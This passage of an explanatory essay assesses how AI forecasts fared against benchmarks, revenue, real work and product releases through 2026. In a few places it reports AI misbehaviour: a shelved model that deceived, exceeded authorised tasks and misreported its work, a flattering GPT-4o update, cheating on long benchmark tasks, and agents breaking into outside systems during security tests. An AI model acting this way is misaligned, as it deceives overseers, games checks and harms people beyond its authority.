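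| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, somewhat too low on OSWorld, much too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was lower than the survey respondents', even though Todd made it more than half a year later and for a date a year further off. Survey results clearly depend a lot on who answers.

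AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered after the announcement only had to predict a much smaller rise. The RE-Bench result is probably a little low, because nobody had tested two strong rivals to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model that achieved it.

The respondents' largest error was on revenue. They expected about half of what the companies achieved, even though they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group. The starting figure was out of date, since the three companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. The respondents also overestimated how much the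 public would worry about AI.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. A team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, which describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The team included many measurable predictions so that people could check them.

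In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that actual progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would stretch to 32, so its events for January 2027 would happen in December 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario places at the end of 2027, would arrive in mid-2029 at 65% and around the end of 2028 at 75%. These dates assume a constant pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect.

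The predictions behind the overall figure varied widely in accuracy. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% by the middle of 2025, below the scenario's 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the gap had widened, with Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $65 billion, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company.

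Time horizons are awkward to score because the originally published graph contained an error. Progress was almost exactly as fast as a central run of the forecasters' model predicted, but only 66% as fast as the graph predicted. The overall score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories before averaging, and a simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75% in February.

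*AI 2027* also described the most likely course of events, which came earlier than its authors' median forecast. Similarly, a planner who schedules the most likely number of test rounds will usually be late, because the median number is higher. An over-optimistic scenario of this kind is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than an over-optimistic median.

### Company leaders

Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and that the dates they predicted were only slightly too early. Todd thinks anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

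In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September, but it wasn't. By the middle of 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (2026), and Anthropic probably relies on AI more than most software companies do. Amodei was roughly right about the direction and size of the change, but at least nine months too early even for his own company.

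That is a much smaller error than Tesla's or Waymo's, but the two records aren't quite comparable, because Todd scored mostly short-range predictions. The leaders' boldest claims, about superintelligence within a few years, can't be scored yet, and most of LEAP's forecasts were far more cautious.

### The authors of AI 2027 change their minds

After publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo and his coauthors first moved their dates later. By the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, was late 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the date to mid-2028 because time horizons were doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had thought, and because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6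 had impressed them. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier.

The large revision came on 10 November and concerned a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the group, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) now all think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

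Their main reason was a METR report published five days earlier. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

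The estimate rests partly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine the results of many benchmarks. Its models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 they have gained about 29 a year, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The acceleration added 0.9 times the earlier rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so the use of AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

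Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, they had listed AI's contribution to research among the areas progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted. Their model, with Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4%. Forecasters known for expecting fast progress had therefore underestimated it on the measure they cared about most.

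They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, gave February 2027.

METR's estimate is the weak point. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument properly. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted this in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster.

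The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised both points itself. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's estimates of the new rate ranged from 1.1 times the earlier rate, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions about how to measure the difficulty of the tests.

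Staff at Anthropic think AI has a much larger effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from quick polls, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

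Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but a 2027 date depends on that acceleration continuing, and the estimate of its size comes from one company over one year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Earlier forecasts on a related question, from a 2025 METR pilot survey with only 18 participants, are still open. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that AI progress would become at least three times as fast for two years before 2029.

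### Why most forecasts were too slow

Many forecasters didn't trust the recent trend. METR originally found that time horizons had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It also saw signs of faster growth in 2024, but from only six data points. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that later models confirmed the faster trend, with time horizons doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

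Todd admits to having often guessed halfway between the two trends, a guess that can still be far off. Suppose the time horizon is one hour today. After two years, it would be about 11 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 116 hours if it doubled every three and a half. A forecaster who assumed a doubling every five and a quarter months, halfway between the two, would expect 24 hours. That is about twice the true figure if the slow trend returns, but only about a fifth of it if the fast one continues.

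People also misread scores that follow an S-curve. Benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. On the standard version of this curve, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow at a constant percentage rate. This means that, while scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had treated the rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%.

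The choice of curve can matter a lot. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year. A straight line through those two points gives 70% nine months later, while an S-curve gives 91%. The actual score was 94%. But the S-curve forecast is very sensitive to the starting point. Starting from o3's 24%, instead of the 2% of a few weeks earlier, lowers it to 55%.

Some of AI Digest's respondents applied this reasoning to SWE-bench Verified and forecast too high a score. They expected the score to climb quickly to about 90%, where faulty questions might stop it, but it slowed down near 80%. Epoch AI could not fully explain the slowdown.

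Growing investment probably also contributed to the forecasting error. In its 2025 pilot, METR described the investment needed just to maintain the current rate of progress as "potentially unsustainable". A forecaster who expected the money to run out would also have expected slower progress. Instead, revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025 and had more than tripled again by July 2026, which made it easier for companies to pay for larger computers. Nobody has measured how much of the error this explains, and METR thinks computing power was not the reason for the latest acceleration at Anthropic.

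The questions also favour fast progress. Nearly all of them are about the best score by any system, so only one system has to succeed, and companies can test a model before it is reliable enough for customers. In both respects, forecasting a benchmark score is more like forecasting the cost of solar power than forecasting when a new aircraft will be ready.

In mathematics, Todd also wrongly expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many people who knew both AI and mathematics seem to have thought the same. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

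### Are the tests misleading?

A sceptic could reply, with some justification, that people design benchmarks around tasks that AI is about to master. A test on which every system scores zero for ten years attracts little attention, and few people would organise a forecast about it. Forecasters can see the current scores and could allow for this effect, but popular benchmarks still aren't a fair sample of everything AI might learn to do.

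But the objection fails for mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the Millennium problems in 2000 because they were important and hard, and one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, had by then gone unsolved for 141 years. Nobody designed the Mathematical Olympiad for computers either. Most forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is not a benchmark.

A better version of the objection is that nearly all of these tests have answers that are easy to check. Understanding AI suggests that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not be nearly as capable outside mathematics and programming, and could still struggle to plan a wedding. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can complete in real work at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the benchmarks imply.

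Companies also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which can raise a score without making the model more useful. But if this were the main reason forecasts were too low, forecasters should have underestimated scores most on the tests that companies cared about most. SWE-bench Verified was one of these, and Anthropic often put it first when announcing a model. Some of AI Digest's respondents forecast high scores on it for that reason, and it was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high.

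Cheating is a more serious problem for long tasks. When METR reviewed runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). Removing 16% of the successes would lower a 50% success rate to 42%. That would shorten the measured time horizon, but cheating could explain a tenfold rise in a year only if it had also become far more common. Cheating can't explain the Riemann proof, because Lean checks every step.

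Long time horizons are also hard to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, but Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest. The best public models in early 2026 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success, with a plausible range of 5 to 61 hours, so a forecaster who had predicted anything in that range could claim to have been right. The 80% horizons that LEAP asked about are shorter and less uncertain.

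The strongest objection is that the questions are few and related. Scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld tend to rise with scores on the other three benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, and Epoch AI thinks they may all reflect the same underlying ability. If so, five forecasts that turn out too low are closer to one piece of evidence than five. The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 and the methods behind the mathematics results of 2026 could each have made a whole set of forecasts wrong at once.

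But forecasters have been too pessimistic in several periods. Those who underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in 2021 could not have known about reasoning models, but those who joined LEAP in 2025 had already seen them. Each group could learn from the previous group's errors, yet most still expected too little progress. AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark results much more accurately, which shows that the mistake was avoidable.

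Scoring forecasts before they have all come due creates another bias. With cultured meat, the most optimistic predictions came due first. With the long-range AI surveys, errors of pessimism show up first, because a forecast of 2054 can be proved wrong by 2026 only if AI gets there early. If the same researchers predicted another achievement for 2035 and AI doesn't manage it until 2060, nobody will know that forecast was too optimistic until 2035 has passed. The 2054 forecast was badly wrong, but we can't tell from it how often such surveys err in each direction.

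Experts' changing answers don't settle this either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Experts evidently thought the dates given in 2022 were too late, but both events are still in the future, and the new dates could turn out too early. Forecasts for the end of 2025 or 2026 avoid this problem, because anyone can check on the due date whether they were too high or too low. Most of those about benchmarks and revenue were too low.

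## AI products in testing and in daily use

Most of the AI forecasts since 2021 predicted the best score any system would reach on a test. People who use AI at work care more about how much time it saves on their own tasks, after they find and fix its mistakes. The first careful trial to measure this found that experienced users had been far too optimistic.

### Programmers who expected to save time

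*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers chose at random which tasks the programmers could use AI for. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it.

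After the trial, the programmers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. This kind of mistake is harder to learn from than a missed delivery date, which is obvious, because someone who uses AI on a task never finds out how long it would have taken without AI.

The slowdown may not apply to other programmers or to later tools. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. The results probably differ partly because METR's programmers already knew their projects very well, so AI helped them less.

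METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI might have made no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's decision to cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also reduced participation. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers it surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

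This can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to one hour each, so it saves 27 of the 100 hours. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving. METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit for this reason. The forecast of a 24% saving was clearly wrong in early 2025, but it may have been about right a year later.

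People's own estimates are still weak evidence of the size of the benefit. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, participants thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. But the first trial, which was running in March 2025, found a slowdown. The results aren't directly comparable, because the trial measured speed rather than value. Still, METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

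### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also check how well AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, do the work that staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) did this in September for work given by the company's own researchers. In a November update, OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

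The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a new model, 35% at launching the training, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam uses these figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is at real work. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and those at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. Naam had already raised the 16-minute figure to allow for failures that weren't the agents' fault, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions.

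The choice of an 80% success rate greatly affects how long a task agents seem able to handle. A standard S-curve through OpenAI's two October figures reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, which matches Naam's figure, but 50% at about 2.2 hours. If an agent had the same risk of failing in every minute of work, the tasks it completed 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completed half the time. Here they are only about an eighth as long, probably because agents also fail at many short tasks of the kinds they are bad at.

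Some critics think even 80% is too low a standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is "a low bar" and that nobody has figures for 95% or 99%.

Other replies to Naam concern how the companies and METR take their measurements. Staff choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change over time. The success rate will understate the models' improvement if staff hand over harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if they learn which jobs agents do badly and stop handing those over. OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from such changes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which suggests that the success rate may understate progress.

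The lengths also mean different things. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project. Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume an expert, this alone could shrink the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. Even then, the agents would look considerably better on a benchmark than they are at work.

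Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the tasks themselves. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR acknowledges its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, and the tasks rarely involve other people or tight limits on resources. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in a real workplace the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work is good.

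If success at real work doubled every four months, as benchmark results do, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of only about 20 months, or five doublings. Naam says the gap is widening, because the tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. But four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, especially when staff were changing what they delegated.

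Google DeepMind's own report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives Naam some support. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the code that Google DeepMind put into use, but people still had to edit about 88% of the changes. The share of changes that staff handed over completely rose only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. A forecast of how much code AI will write can therefore come true long before people can leave the work to it.

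Agents that often fail can still speed up research if people catch their mistakes, so these figures don't contradict METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. But the cause of that speedup is disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

### Paid freelance projects

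The strongest evidence against Naam's pessimism comes from freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

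A sixteenfold rise in 13 months suggests that AI is improving at more than puzzles with answers a computer can check. Anyone who concluded from the first result that AI would be useless for such projects for years would have been much too pessimistic.

But Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly 59% of the projects. A client who gave it ten could expect about four acceptable results, and would have to work out which four. This may still be useful if the client can judge the work at a glance, as with a logo, but it is much less useful for a building plan if the client can't tell a faulty one from a sound one.

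### Right once and right every time

A high average score can also hide unreliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average score fell to 85.8%. All five solved at least one problem in every group within four attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently. Probability accounts for much of the drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time has only about an 89% chance of being right four times in a row (0.97^4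 ≈ 0.89).

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues wrote their original questions so that at least one of five earlier models would get each question wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. The exam also leaves out long tasks, in which an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

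The difference between 97% and 100% accuracy can determine whether an AI system saves a business any labour. If the system processes 1,000 invoices a day and gets 97% of them right, 30 are wrong. Unless it can flag the doubtful ones, a clerk has to check all 1,000. A forecaster could correctly predict 97% accuracy and still be years too early in predicting that the business would no longer need the clerk.

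### Releases that tests failed to stop, and releases they delayed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company reported in May that the model had scored well in its tests and that the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for flattery and released the update anyway.

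The trial with users was a kind of beta test, but it measured how much they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had contributed to the problem.

Apple postponed an AI product that did not work reliably. In June 2024, it announced a new version of its assistant, Siri, that would draw on people's messages and other personal information and carry out actions in their apps. In March 2025, it said these features would take longer than it had thought. According to Bloomberg, a manager told staff that they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, later said that the first design could not reach the quality customers expected, so engineers had moved to a second one. In February 2026, 20 months after the announcement, Bloomberg reported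 that the second design had also run into problems in testing.

Siri's success rate would be respectable on a difficult benchmark, but someone who asked it to do five things a day would see at least one failure a day on average. In some of those failures, Siri could send a message to the wrong person.

Companies sometimes cancel AI models for reasons other than faults found in testing. Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026, missed the date, and then dropped the model to concentrate on its successor, according to CzechCrunch's *Google po odmlce vrací úder, jeho nová AI má rozdrtit i ChatGPT*. Analysts estimated that training it had cost about $400 million. The successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored nearly 78% on a test of repairing real software, but some Google employees said it struggled with their own programming work, especially user interface design.

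OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of problems found in internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks that people had authorised, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, at most seven weeks after the planned date for GPT-6.1, whereas the Army's Spider mines needed seven extra years to get through their tests.

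### Why AI might escape the usual delay

AI can move faster partly because a single success is enough to show a new ability if a computer can check it, as would be the case with a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A weapon, by contrast, has to work repeatedly for ordinary troops before anyone counts it as finished.

This advantage is much smaller when people have to judge the result. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

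Agents have similar trouble with open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which a Princeton-based team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but soon abandoned them after trying them on poor data, and they left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When they found weaknesses in reviewing their own work, they mostly added caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the versions they were judging, but agents with higher benchmark scores would not necessarily avoid these problems.

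Users also put up with more errors from AI than from most products, provided they can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand and an agent has a 46% chance of completing it. On average, the agent saves 0.46 × 180 ≈ 83 minutes, minus the time spent checking. The user therefore gains about an hour on average if the check takes 20 minutes, but loses about 7 minutes if it takes 90.

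OpenAI's researchers evidently think they benefit from using AI. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the company's newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct, and METR's first trial showed that skilled users can misjudge whether they are saving time. Driverless cars had to be highly reliable before their makers could offer the service, because passengers can't check a car's decisions before it acts.

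AI companies can also treat a release as a beta test. Greenstein points out that OpenAI's language models did not work well in 2019 or 2020, and that the company improved them through repeated revisions and long conversations with beta users before launching ChatGPT in November 2022. With hundreds of millions of users, a company can discover in hours a fault that a small trial would miss. But the fault can also harm the users who discover it, as the GPT-4o update shows.

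Finally, a company can replace faulty software everywhere at once. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, whereas the makers of the leak detector would have had to visit every house with a jammed valve. But engineers can't always correct one behaviour of an AI model without affecting others. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones but also less honest, and that OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further instead of patching it. Apple likewise had to redesign Siri completely.

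Fixing a product quickly after release doesn't help if the first failure could do serious damage. During security tests in 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into real outside systems. After one such incident in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. In August it added further restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power it devoted to those models fell by 59% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed, so the problem held back one product but did little to slow the company's research as a whole.

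The strongest models may face longer delays. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do this, AI's abilities could keep growing faster than forecasters expect while the public waits longer than expected to use them.
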